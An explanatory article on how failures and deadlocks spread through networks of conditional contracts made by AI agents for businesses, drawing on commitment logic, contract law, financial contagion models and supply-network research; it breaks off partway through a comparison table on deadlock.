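# Cascading obligations in networks of contracts between AI agents

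## What are interlocking contracts between AI agents, and do they exist yet?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as ordering or paying, for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents have begun to make deals for their principals, and one deal can depend on another. For example, a seller's agent might promise goods only if a supplier's agent delivers first. Contracts that depend on one another are said to interlock. Firms have signed interlocking contracts for as long as there have been supply chains, and the ways they fail are well known. One party fails to pay and causes others to fail too, everybody waits for somebody else to act first, or a firm discovers that its contracts together commit it to more than it knowingly agreed to. Agents could make such contracts faster and in greater numbers, perhaps without a person reading them.

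A small chain will do as an example. A retailer wants 200 lamps, and its agent agrees to pay an assembler on delivery. The assembler's agent agrees to deliver the lamps if the parts arrive. The parts maker's agent agrees to ship the parts if somebody has booked a carrier. The carrier's agent, once it has a booking, agrees to bring the parts to the assembler. (Leave aside the carrier's fee and what the assembler pays for its parts.)

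### Writing the promises down

Computer scientists who study software agents have a compact notation for this. They call a promise from one party to another a commitment, and Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, write it as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. Munindar Singh, of North Carolina State University, has worked on the idea since about 1991. In plainer words the four slots are debtor, creditor, condition and result, and the debtor need not owe money. The lamp chain then looks like this:

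- C(parts maker, assembler, *carrier booked*, *parts shipped*)
- C(carrier, parts maker, *parts shipped*, *parts arrive*)
- C(assembler, retailer, *parts arrive*, *lamps delivered*)
- C(retailer, assembler, *lamps delivered*, *payment made*)

The contracts interlock only in that the result in each line is the condition in the line below it. The top line is unusual because its condition is that a carrier is booked, which nobody in the list has promised to do. A booking is also itself a contract, so the parts maker's promise depends on another promise being made. The notation allows this. Singh's retrospective essay *Commitments in multiagent systems* describes commitments that refer to the conditions, results or creation of other commitments as a way to capture a whole network of relationships.

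The table shows the life cycle of a commitment, combining the states in Meneguzzi and colleagues' paper with two kinds of transfer from Singh's essay. Both works call a commitment "detached" once its condition is met; "triggered" is a plainer word for this.

| Event | Who or what causes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The debtor | The commitment is active, but the debtor owes nothing yet |
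| Triggering | The condition comes true | The debtor now owes the result |
| Fulfilment | The result comes about | The commitment ends, satisfied |
| Expiry | The condition fails, for instance at a deadline | The commitment lapses |
| Cancellation before the trigger | The debtor | The commitment ends without a violation |
| Cancellation after the trigger | The debtor | Violation |
| Release | The creditor | The commitment ends without a violation |
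| Delegation | The debtor | A new debtor takes over |
| Assignment | The creditor | A new creditor takes over |

Conditions can also be met one at a time. Singh's example is a pharmacy that promises medicine if a customer pays and shows a prescription. Once the customer has shown the prescription, the pharmacy is committed to providing the medicine if the customer pays.

The notation treats cancellation more leniently than the law often does. A firm that renounces a binding contract can be in breach even before its own duty falls due. The life cycle models promises, so the legal effect of a cancellation would depend on the actual contract.

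Still, the model is precise enough to show that a party can lose out without anyone breaking a promise to it, which is easy to miss in prose. Suppose the carrier loses the parts. The parts maker shipped them, so its commitment is satisfied. The carrier's commitment was triggered when it took the parts, so it is in violation, but only towards the parts maker. The assembler's condition has failed, so its commitment expires, and so does the retailer's commitment to pay. The retailer is left with empty shelves.

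If the assembler instead promises the lamps unconditionally, "true" replaces the condition in the notation: C(assembler, retailer, *true*, *lamps delivered*). The same lost parts now put the assembler in default to the retailer, and the carrier is still in default as before. Who bears the loss therefore depends on how a person, or their agent, worded a condition.

It is tempting to read the four lines as one long promise, "book a carrier and the retailer will get its lamps". No one made that promise. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, does consider a chaining rule:

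$$\text{from } C(r,u),\quad u \vdash s,\quad C(s,v)\quad \text{infer}\quad C(r,v)$$

Here *u* ⊢ *s* means that *s* follows from *u*. The rule joins two promises that the same debtor has made to the same creditor, and even for that case Singh doubts that it is natural in general. In the lamp chain, every link but one changes both the debtor and the creditor, and the remaining link swaps them, so the rule does not apply, even though the dependence runs the whole length of the chain.

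This arrangement can be drawn in two ways. The first, the obligation network, has a dot for each firm and an arrow from each debtor to its creditor: carrier to parts maker, parts maker to assembler, assembler to retailer, and retailer back to assembler for the money. The second has a dot for each commitment and an arrow from one commitment to another when the result of the first is the condition of the second. This gives a straight line of four commitments. The carrier's commitment comes directly before the assembler's in that line, although the two firms have no contract with each other. The carrier owes delivery to the parts maker, so only the parts maker can release it or assign the claim. Similarly, in Singh's essay, a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer, who stands to gain but is not the creditor.

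### Whom an agent's deal binds

The notation has slots for names, and it matters who is named when AI agents are involved. Singh insists that a commitment is a relationship between parties that can exist regardless of what either believes or intends. Legislators reached a similar position because they had to deal with machines that nobody thought had intentions.

The basic rule in the United States comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an overview by the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14, as published in the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. In their commentary,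 the drafters treat an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, and find the necessary intention in how the machine is programmed and used. One of their examples, much like the lamp chain, is an automaker's computer that orders from a supplier's computer within preset limits. They also foresaw software that learns and acts beyond its preset instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if such software appeared.

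In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted an international counterpart, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which expressly addresses AI and machine-to-machine dealing (UN Information Service, 2024). A model law has no force until a country enacts it. This one covers systems that behave non-deterministically. Under a provision that matters particularly for conditional promises, a contract is not invalid merely because its terms draw on a data source that keeps changing, such as a shipment-tracking feed that triggers a payment.

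Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they have none, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this. If the assembler's agent orders 20,000 sets of parts instead of 200, the order is by default the assembler's. Under article 8, however, which countries may leave out, the parts maker may not rely on the order if the assembler could not reasonably have expected it and the parts maker knew, or should have known, that the assembler did not expect it. Businesses may eventually settle more of this by contract, using standard terms that Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting with UNCITRAL for the European Law Institute. These terms, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, were a working draft as of May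 2026.

Deborah DeMott, who was the sole reporter for the current American restatement of agency law, argues in a 2026 article that the word "agent" changes none of this. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews the article and quotes DeMott's description of agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". In law, an agent is a person who consents to act for another, owes that other loyalty, and can be made to pay for losses, which requires assets. Software meets none of these requirements. DeMott still thinks the agency law doctrine of apparent authority could help place liability on whoever presents an AI tool to the world. Under that doctrine, someone who presents another as having authority is responsible for what third parties reasonably believed. Mik is less sure, because if the software is a tool, its user is liable anyway, and outsiders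 may not see the software as a separate entity from the company behind it. Mik thinks the doctrine would be even harder to apply where two AI agents deal with each other.

Other scholars, including Kolt (2026) in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, find agency law a more useful frame. This choice matters for chains of contracts because agency law treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, where that knowledge is material to the agent's duties. If a retailer's agent had come across news of the parts maker's troubles, the retailer could then count as having known of them, even though no human there did. On DeMott's view, no such rule follows automatically.

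The disagreement matters less for the basic question than it seems to, though, because on the tool view and under both statutes the debtor or creditor is the firm that deploys the agent, never the agent itself. These rules also apply to only one contract at a time. The parts maker can use them to determine whether it has a contract with the assembler, but the retailer can't use them to learn anything about the carrier.

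### What agents were buying in late 2026

AI agents already spend money for people and businesses. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, reports that personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots have brought ordinary consumers into the market, and that Mastercard's Agent Pay lets such agents buy from retailers and pay parking tickets. In a Mastercard demonstration, a maker of granola bars gives an agent $400 to build and run a social media campaign, and the agent uses the money to buy images, music, a script and advertising space. Experimenters have also let agents trade with each other. In Anthropic's Project Deal, for instance, agents bought and sold on behalf of the company's staff.

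The best-measured part of this market runs on x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A developer puts digital dollars in an agent's wallet, and the agent pays for data, computing power or help from another AI model as it works, without anyone approving each purchase. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) gives figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis. Agents had made about 1,500 x402 payments on the Base blockchain by the middle of 2025, and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment has fallen from 73 days to 18 minutes.

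Those counts need a large discount. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. It classed 21% of them as fictitious and 64% as transfers within clusters of linked wallets. The remaining 15% or so, about 20 million payments, might be trade between separate parties. Payments are easy to fake because the intermediary covers the transaction fee and the blockchain doesn't show who controls a wallet. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), which counted only transfers it could match to 21 known intermediaries, found 11.6 million payments worth $639,049. The two studies are hard to reconcile, but both totals are small.

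In an x402 purchase, the buyer's payment goes through before the seller delivers the result, as *A402* (2026) explains. In the notation, the seller has a commitment C(seller, buyer, *payment made*, *service delivered*). The payment triggers this commitment at once, after which the buyer owes nothing, and if all goes well the seller fulfils it moments later. The seller may instead take the money and deliver nothing, a weakness that *A402* sets out to repair by tying payment to performance. Even a hundred million such purchases do not form an obligation network, because none leaves a standing promise that anyone else could rely on.

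The granola bar campaign is similar. The music is worthless to the principal if the script falls through, so for her the purchases depend on each other, but the composer's duties do not depend on the scriptwriter's.

Mandate protocols are meant to let a merchant check that a person authorised what an agent is trying to buy. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, the principal signs a digital record, called a mandate, of what the agent may buy and within what limits. A mandate can contain conditions, such as "buy the tickets if the price falls below $100". This gives the agent permission to buy but doesn't commit the principal to the purchase, so the ticket seller cannot insist on the sale if the price drops.

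Several such systems are competing. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, and PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that by November rival AI companies were working on common protocols. In dealings between businesses, where a lamp chain would arise, agents have started with payments. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes agents taking over invoice payments while Visa and Mastercard compete to set the rules on who may authorise them. An agent that pays an invoice performs a contract that people may well have negotiated.

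There is much less evidence on agents linked to other agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government that drew on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They found that "multi‑agent coordination by design is rare" as of mid-2026. Firms had several agents but were not connecting them, apart from coding tools that give sub-tasks to copies of themselves. Agents that dealt with outsiders mostly did narrow work such as reading submitted documents or answering customers' questions. When one agent passed a case to another, it was usually in a single hand-off with the full context attached.

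This is a small snapshot (the study thanks ten people for their advice on industry practice), and it concerns connected agents in general, not contracts. The payment counts don't measure contracts either, because they record money that has moved, not outstanding promises. A chain of conditional deals between agents could exist today without showing up in any of these figures. But if firms seldom connect their own agents to each other, chains across four companies are probably uncommon. In June 2026 an executive at the payments company Adyen called agent commerce as a whole "barely off zero", in PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026). By October, Mastercard's head of product was describing "a bit of a turning point" to Roberts. Both were talking about purchases. The long record of large networks of promises that depend on one another comes from banks and suppliers.

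## How does one failure to pay or deliver spread to others?

Economists have mostly studied how failure spreads among banks, which promise each other money. Money is the easier case because a debtor that can't pay everything can still pay part, and a creditor can make up the shortfall with money from any source. But an assembler that is missing one component may have no use for the others. In both cases, default means failing to pay or perform as promised, and contagion means the spread of default from one party to others through what they owe one another.

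### Who can pay what

Suppose A owes B 100, B owes C 90 and C owes A 60. Apart from these debts, A has 50, B has 10 and C has 5. To pay in full, A needs money from C, C needs money from B, and B needs money from A.

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, found what is now the standard way out of this circle. Each party pays the lesser of what it owes and what it has, counting both its own money and whatever the others actually pay it:

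$$p_i = \min\Big(\bar p_i,\; e_i + \sum_j \pi_{ji}\,p_j\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the total that party *i* pays, $\bar p_i$ is the total it owes, $e_i$ is its money from outside the network, and $\pi_{ji}$ is the share of party *j*'s debts owed to *i*. Payments that satisfy this rule for everyone at once are called clearing payments. As in ordinary bankruptcy law, nobody pays more than it has, a defaulter's owners keep nothing until its creditors are paid in full, and a defaulter with several creditors pays each the same fraction of what it owes them.

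Clearing payments always exist, and under mild conditions there is only one set of them. Eisenberg and Noe's draft of June 1999, which survives as an attachment to Bleicher's memo *Meeting with Bloomberg LP* (2010) at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, includes an example of why the conditions matter. Two parties owe each other a dollar and have no other money. The rule holds if both pay in full, if both pay nothing, or if both pay 37 cents. If one of them has a cent, they can settle both debts by passing it back and forth a hundred times. Only full payment then satisfies the rule, because with anything less that party would still hold a cent while in default.

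In the example of A, B and C, all three can pay at first, and they end up with 10, 20 and 35. Then A loses its 50. To find the new clearing payments, we first assume that everyone pays in full and then check who can't. A would receive 60 from C but owes 100, so it defaults and pays 60. That leaves B with 70 to pay a debt of 90, so B defaults too and pays 70. C has that 70 and 5 of its own, so it can still pay A the full 60, as assumed, and the process stops. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a procedure of this kind needs at most as many rounds as there are parties. They also suggested measuring a party's exposure to the others by the round in which it defaults. Here A defaults in the first round because of its own loss, and B defaults in the second only because A did.

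| | All well | A loses 50 | A loses 50, and defaulters lose half of what they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays B (owes 100) | 100 | 60 | 2.9 |
| B pays C (owes 90) | 90 | 70 | 6.4 |
| C pays A (owes 60) | 60 | 60 | 5.7 |
| A is left with | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B is left with | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| C is left with | 35 | 15 | 0 |

In the middle column, A bears 10 of the loss of 50, B bears 20 and C bears 20. C stops the contagion because it had 35 to spare. The unpaid debts come to 60, more than the 50 actually lost, because part of the loss is counted twice as bad debt. The 1999 draft similarly warns that changes in total asset values can badly mislead anyone measuring a shock to a group of tightly connected companies.

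### What default itself costs

In the middle column, default moves losses around but destroys no value. Real insolvencies are more wasteful, because a failing bank may have to sell assets quickly at a poor price or offer its borrowers a discount for repaying early (*Network models of financial systemic risk*, 2017). *Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network* (Rogers and Veraart, 2013) added such costs to the Eisenberg-Noe rule. In the notation of *Default Ambiguity* (Papp and Wattenhofer, 2020), a defaulter can pay out only a fraction α of its own money and a fraction β of what others pay it.

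The right-hand column sets both fractions to one half, a value chosen for easy arithmetic rather than estimated. The same loss of 50 now brings payments down to about 2.9, 6.4 and 5.7. The first round of payments shows why they fall so far. A receives 60 from C, loses half and pays B 30. B now has 40, loses half and pays C 20. C, which stopped the contagion before, has 25 against a debt of 60, so it now defaults too and pays A only 12.5.

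But A's 30 depended on receiving 60 from C. So A pays 6.25 instead, and round it goes again. Without default costs, A, B and C could settle 190 of debt with only 15 of their own money, because the same money went round the ring repeatedly. With default costs it shrinks by half at each of three stops, so only an eighth survives a full lap. The payments in the table are what B's 10 and C's 5 can support under those conditions. The costs eat up the whole 15, and nobody is left with anything. (The unpaid debts now add up to 235, although the three parties had only 65 between them to begin with.)

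A small increase in the cost of default can also cause a sudden jump in the damage. As long as a defaulter loses less than about 12% of what it has, C can pay its 60 in full. Just past that point, C defaults too, and its payment drops from 60 to about 37.

Default costs also bring back the ambiguity of the two penniless parties. At the start, A still has its 50 and everyone can pay. But if all three were in default anyway, each losing half of what it had, payments of about 31, 21 and 13 would also satisfy the rule. Each would be short because another was, so none could escape default alone. In *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, Jackson and Pernoud (2020) call such defaults self-fulfilling and trace them to cycles of debt. Cancelling the 60 common to all three debts would remove the bad outcome here. The round-by-round procedure never finds that outcome because it starts by assuming that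 everyone pays, so it forecasts only the best case.

Cycles are not an oddity of textbook examples. Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2017), in *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps*, describe them as overwhelmingly common in real financial networks. They also explain why regulators like clearing models: for plain debts a computer finds the payments quickly, so a stress test can repeat the calculation thousands of times for a hundred or more banks. (Contracts that pay out when a third party defaults can leave the rule without any solution.)

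### When more links help

More connections in a network of debts can spread defaults further, but they don't always. Jackson and Pernoud show why with a network of identical banks. Each bank has investments worth 12 and has lent 10 to other banks. It owes 10 to depositors and 10 to other banks, so its assets exceed its debts by 2. One bank's investments then drop to 8, and it repays nothing on at least one of its loans.

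If each bank has divided its lending among four others, each loan is 2.5. That is more than the lender's cushion, so the lender also fails and defaults on a loan of its own, which continues the cascade. If each bank has lent to ten others, each loan is 1 and the lender survives. If banks lend only in pairs, one bank's failure can bring down its partner but no other bank. Failure can therefore spread widely when banks have enough partners to connect them to the rest of the network, but few enough that each loss still exceeds the lender's cushion.

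This is the main finding of Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014), in *Financial Networks and Contagion*. They call the number of partners diversification, and distinguish it from integration, which is how much an organisation depends on its partners overall. Lending in the example stays at 10, so only diversification varies. The paper finds a trade-off in integration too, because an organisation that depends more on others is less exposed to its own bad investments.

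The ten-partner network is safe only if the other banks are healthy when the first one fails. Suppose a second bank's investments fall from 12 to 10 at the same time, perhaps because both banks bought the same mortgages. That uses up its cushion, so a loss of 1 would make it fail. Jackson and Pernoud report evidence that banks with similar portfolios are more likely to lend to each other, so this is a realistic possibility. They also describe models in which banks spread their lending across too few partners, because each bank ignores what its own failure would cost the others.

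The discussion so far holds the size of the shock fixed and varies the network. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows that a larger shock changes which networks are most stable. The result is general, but five firms are enough to illustrate it. Each firm earns 12 and must first pay 10 to outsiders such as employees and the tax authority, which leaves 2. Each firm also owes 20 to other firms in the group and is owed 20 by them. One firm then earns less than expected. The table shows how many firms default, including that one, assuming default itself adds no further costs.

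| How the debts run | One firm earns 7 less | One firm earns 11 less |
|---|---|---|
| In a ring, each firm owing the next | 3 | 5 |
| Every firm owes every other equally | 1 | 5 |
| A pair and a trio with no debts between them | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

The loss of 7 leaves the unlucky firm 5 short after it uses up its own 2. In a ring, the next firm bears all 5, covers 2 and passes on 3. The firm after that covers 2 and passes on 1, which the fourth firm absorbs. If every firm owes every other, the shortfall splits into four losses of 1.25, which the creditors can each cover.

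The loss of 11, however, exceeds the 10 that the five firms have to spare between them. If all five are linked, each creditor loses 2.25, which is 0.25 more than it can cover. Each creditor then pays the others less, including the firm that took the original loss, which falls further behind, until all five default. When a loss is smaller than the network's total spare money, the fully linked network is the safest possible and the ring is the most fragile. When the loss is larger, the two are equally bad, and it is better to have groups with few debts between them.

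Separate groups do better because they shield some firms' spare money from the loss, but outside creditors then bear more of it. When all five firms are linked, a loss of 11 uses up their combined spare money of 10, and the unlucky firm's employees and other outside creditors, who have the first claim on it, lose the remaining 1. If the unlucky firm is in the pair, those outsiders lose 7, and the three other firms survive. Acemoglu and colleagues still count this as the better result because, in their model, each default also destroys a project that would have paid off later, though employees waiting for wages might disagree.

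These results arise because a creditor receives at most what it is owed, however well the debtor does, but can receive much less. One debtor's good year therefore doesn't make up for another's bad one. Where gains and losses pass through in equal proportion, as in some models of trade between industries, a ring is as stable as any other regular network.

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England used the phrase "robust yet fragile" for financial networks that absorb small shocks but spread large ones. Jackson and Pernoud credit Gai and Kapadia (2010) with studying this property in detail. Gai and Kapadia's simulations also include a second route of contagion, in which a failing bank sells its assets, the price drops, and other banks that hold the same assets take losses even if the failing bank owed them nothing. This channel is the hardest of those described here to detect from a list of contracts.

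Acemoglu and colleagues also show that if every debt in the network grows by the same factor, the network becomes more fragile, although nobody's net position has changed. This result is directly relevant to agents that can make contracts easily and in bulk. In the five-firm group, each firm owes 20 and can claim 20. These amounts cancel out, but each firm is still exposed if the firms that owe it money fail to pay.

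These theorems assume firms of equal size with equal debts. Real financial networks usually have a few large banks at the centre and many small ones around them. Elliott, Golub and Jackson's simulations, as Jackson and Pernoud describe them, suggest that some of the benefit of having many partners can be lost when the large banks are heavily exposed to a bank that fails. The rule that more links are safer up to a point is therefore a poor guide to a network with one dominant supplier or payment provider, though it is a fair summary for a group of similar firms.

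### When a part does not arrive

If the parts maker in the lamp chain sends 150 switches for 200 lamps, the assembler can still make 150 lamps. If it sends none, the assembler can't make any, however many bulbs and cables it has, because other parts can't replace a switch. Debts are different because 60 from one debtor is as useful to a creditor as 60 from another.

Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, built a model around this fact. Each firm needs several custom-made inputs, and for each of them it has a few possible suppliers. (Airbus could not buy the engine of its A380 off the shelf; Rolls-Royce developed one for it.) Any supply relationship may break down for reasons of its own, such as a strike, a fire, a late shipment or a misread specification. A firm can produce only if, for every input, at least one supplier is itself able to produce and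 the relationship with that supplier holds up. In a very deep network, where suppliers have suppliers who have suppliers, the share of firms able to produce satisfies

$$r = \big[\,1-(1-xr)^n\,\big]^m$$

- *r* is the reliability of the network, meaning the probability that a given firm can produce.
- *x* is the strength of a relationship, meaning the probability that it works.
- *n* is the number of possible suppliers for each input.
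- *m* is the number of different inputs that each firm needs.

A given supplier delivers with probability *xr*, where *r* is the probability that it can produce and *x* is the probability that the relationship works. All *n* suppliers of an input fail to deliver with probability $(1-xr)^n$, so at least one delivers with probability $1-(1-xr)^n$. The firm needs all *m* inputs, so the formula raises this probability to the power *m*. *r* appears on both sides because in a deep network a supplier is in the same position as its customer.

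If each firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers of each, reliability is about 0.97 when relationships work 90% of the time and about 0.86 when they work 85% of the time. Below about 84.4%, the only solution is *r* = 0, so practically no firm can produce. Reliability therefore drops abruptly from about 0.79 to zero at that threshold. Elliott, Golub and Leduc call this drop a precipice, and prove that there is one whenever firms need at least two inputs and have at least two suppliers for each.

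The bottom tier of the network supplies basic goods that anyone can buy off the shelf. Each tier above is a little less reliable than the one below it, because its suppliers are no longer perfectly reliable. If relationships are strong enough, the decline slows and stops at some level. If they are slightly weaker, reliability keeps falling with every additional tier, which is why the change is so sudden. The table applies the model's rule to networks of different depths, where depth is the number of tiers that need custom-made inputs.

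| Relationship strength *x* | Reliability at 3 tiers | At 10 tiers | In a very deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0 |

In a shallow network, the share of firms able to produce falls gradually rather than suddenly as *x* falls. With *x* at 0.80, four in five firms at the third tier can still produce, so someone watching only those firms would see little reason to worry.

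Adding a third supplier for each input lowers the precipice from 0.844 to about 0.65, but adding a third input, with two suppliers for each, raises it to about 0.90. If firms need only one input each, there is no precipice. With two suppliers, reliability then declines gradually and reaches zero when *x* falls to one half. The sudden collapse therefore comes from needing several inputs at once, so it doesn't occur in a simple chain.

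Such a network can collapse when every relationship weakens slightly at the same time. Elliott, Golub and Leduc give the examples of a political shock that makes contracts harder to enforce, a squeeze on business credit, and the disruption of the Covid-19 pandemic. Independent accidents don't cause this kind of collapse, because *x* already allows for them.

In the model, firms can pay to make their relationships stronger, but over a range of conditions, firms acting separately settle exactly at the precipice, where a planner choosing for all of them would never put them. This happens because each firm weighs the cost against its own profits and not against the benefit to its customers' customers. Once one product is at its precipice, every product that depends on it, directly or indirectly, is in the same fragile state.

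### What happened to real suppliers

Natural disasters let economists measure contagion along supply chains, because an earthquake or hurricane strikes some firms and spares others for reasons unrelated to their contracts. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) compared listed American companies that had a supplier in an area struck by a major disaster with companies that did not. Sales growth at the customers of stricken suppliers fell by two to three percentage points. The effect was much stronger when the supplier made something the customer couldn't easily buy elsewhere. Those customers' other suppliers also lost sales, even though the disaster had not hit them.

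That last result matches the model closely. If an assembler has no switches, it stops ordering bulbs, and the bulb maker loses sales even though it has no contract with the switch maker. The finding about specific inputs also fits, because in the model anything a firm can buy off the shelf is always available.

*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2021) examines the earthquake that struck Japan in 2011. Elliott, Golub and Leduc cite the case as evidence that such shocks travel far from where they begin. The disruption reached the direct and indirect customers of stricken firms, as well as their suppliers. Using a model to add up the effects, the paper estimates that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year.

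In these cases, contagion through supply chains reached firms that had no contract with the stricken one, but it fell far short of collapse. These were regional disasters, though, and the model predicts that a network withstands a local shock fairly well. It predicts sudden collapse only when there is a decline across the whole network. As an example of such a decline, Elliott, Golub and Leduc point to the former Soviet Union, where Blanchard and Kremer (1997) found evidence of a large shock to supply relationships during the move to a market economy. That evidence is consistent with the model, but so much else changed at the same time that it can't settle whether the collapse was as sudden as the equation implies.

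### What carries over to contracts between agents

None of these models was built for AI agents, and no one has measured a cascade of defaults among agents' contracts to test them on. Readers can still check whether the models' assumptions look plausible for such contracts.

The arithmetic of who can pay carries over best. Under the rules described earlier, the debtor is the firm that deploys the agent, so the firm owes the debt whether a person or a program agreed to it. But an agent may pay from a wallet with a fixed balance, and if the wallet is empty, the payment fails even when the firm has plenty of money. Somebody can top up the wallet, so this is a delay rather than an insolvency, but the delay may make another agent's condition fail at its deadline.

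Eisenberg and Noe's model fits the debts in the lamp chain less well, because it takes the amounts owed as given, while the retailer owes the assembler nothing unless the lamps arrive. A missed delivery therefore cancels a payment, and the assembler loses income it may have been counting on to pay somebody else. Neither the supply model nor the payment model alone describes how a missed delivery can lead to a missed payment.

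Clearing also assumes that everyone settles at the same moment and that a defaulter's creditors share equally. Agents that pay each bill as it arrives would not do either by default. If A has 60 left and owes 50 to each of two creditors, equal treatment gives each 30. If A's agent instead pays bills as they arrive, the first creditor receives 50 and the second 10, and the second may be the one that can't afford the loss. A court might later reverse some of these payments, but other agents could have acted on them long before then.

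In the models of debt, the network stays fixed while losses spread through it, but agents could change the network during that time. An agent that can find a replacement switch maker within minutes in effect has more possible suppliers (a larger *n*), and the supply model suggests that even one more helps a great deal. Easier searching and contracting should also lead firms to build stronger relationships. But firms might also use that ease to buy more specialised inputs from more places, which raises *m*, and agents could withdraw from each other out of fear as quickly as they find replacements.

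The most worrying assumption is that failures are independent. In the supply model each relationship fails for its own reasons, and in the lending example ten partners are safer than four only if they don't weaken together. But firms whose agents run on the same AI model may misread the same contract term in the same way. They may also depend on the same payment intermediary, such as one that handles x402 payments. A fault in a shared model or intermediary would lower *x* for everyone at once. For the precipice, how strongly agents' failures are correlated matters more than how often any single agent fails, and the strength of that correlation in practice is an open empirical question.

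For now, chains of agents appear to be short, which probably limits how far failures spread. Reid and colleagues found that few firms connect their agents at all, and much of what agents buy today, such as data and computing power, is close to the off-the-shelf goods that the supply model treats as always available. In that model, the risk of failure would rise only gradually along a chain of three or four agents. But agents that order physical parts join supply chains that people built, which can be much more complex. An Airbus A380, for example, has millions of parts from more than a thousand companies.

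## When do conditional promises leave everyone waiting?

A network of promises can also fail when nobody has suffered a loss. Suppose a seller's agent promises to ship a lamp if the buyer pays, and the buyer's agent promises to pay if the seller ships:

- C(seller, buyer, *paid*, *shipped*)
- C(buyer, seller, *shipped*, *paid*)

Both firms want the trade, but neither condition is met, so neither firm ever owes anything and both commitments eventually expire without a broken promise. Computer scientists call this a deadlock, in which parties wait for one another in a circle and nobody acts.

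### Acting on a promise instead of a deed

In ordinary logic, the two promises read "if the buyer pays, the seller ships" and "if the seller ships, the buyer pays". Both are true if the trade goes through, but also if nobody does anything. Proving that the seller ships requires first proving that the buyer pays, which in turn requires first proving that the seller ships.

Bartoletti and Zunino (2010), in *Primitives for Contract-based Synchronization*, use a second kind of "if", which they call contractual implication and write as ↠. With it, both actions follow from the two promises:

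$$(\text{paid} \twoheadrightarrow \text{shipped}) \land (\text{shipped} \twoheadrightarrow \text{paid}) \;\rightarrow\; \text{paid} \land \text{shipped}$$

With an ordinary "if", we must prove "paid" before we can conclude "shipped", whereas contractual implication lets us assume "shipped" while we prove "paid". Once we assume that the seller ships, the buyer's promise gives us payment. That meets the seller's condition, so we can conclude that the seller ships and the buyer pays. The seller's promise alone wouldn't be enough, because shipping a lamp doesn't prove that anybody pays for it.

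The seller now promises to ship if the buyer *promises* to pay. The buyer's promise can also be conditional, as it is here, provided the two promises fit together. If each firm held out for an unconditional promise, each would again be waiting for the other, this time to promise rather than to act. *Policies for Fair Exchanges of Resources* (2024) proves that the usual operators of linear logic, which tracks resources as they are used up, cannot replace this new "if" one clause at a time.

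Not everyone has to promise in this way. In an example from Bartoletti, Cimoli and colleagues (2013), in *An event-based model for contracts*, three children want to share their toys:

- Alice will lend her toy airplane once she has had a ride on Bob's bike.
- Bob will lend the bike once he has had a turn with Carl's toy car.
- Carl will lend the car if the other two promise to share their toys with him later.

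Alice and Bob are each waiting for someone else to act, and at the start nobody has. Carl needs only a guarantee, which he has, so he lends the car first, "on credit". Bob must then lend the bike, and then Alice must lend the airplane, so everybody gets to play. If Carl also waited for someone else to act, nobody would lend anything.

The model also shows who is to blame if the sharing stops. At the start, only Carl has a duty. After he lends the car, only Bob does, and after Bob lends the bike, only Alice does. If all three insist on deeds, nobody ever has a duty, so nobody is to blame for the deadlock.

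One such promise is enough for a single ring like this, but a more complex network may need several in the right places. *Contract agreements via logic*, also by Bartoletti, Cimoli and colleagues (2013), describes wedding guests in a square grid who will each dance if at least two neighbours do. However large the party is, everyone dances if two guests who share a neighbour are willing to start on a promise. If those two stand far apart, or if there is only one of them, nobody dances. A firm that sees only its own contracts would struggle to tell whether its own willingness to start on a promise would unblock the network.

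### Whoever moves first is exposed

Carl gives up his car before he gets anything back. The table, adapted from a comparison in *Contracts in distributed systems* (Bartoletti, Tuosto and Zunino, 2011), shows how different pairs of promises deal with this risk. A party counts as protected if it can avoid losing out, whatever the other side's contract contains.

| The seller will ship | The buyer will pay | What follows | Who is protected |
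|---|---|---|---|
| once the buyer has paid | unconditionally | Both act, the buyer first | Seller only |
| once the buyer has paid | once the seller has shipped | Nobody acts | Both |
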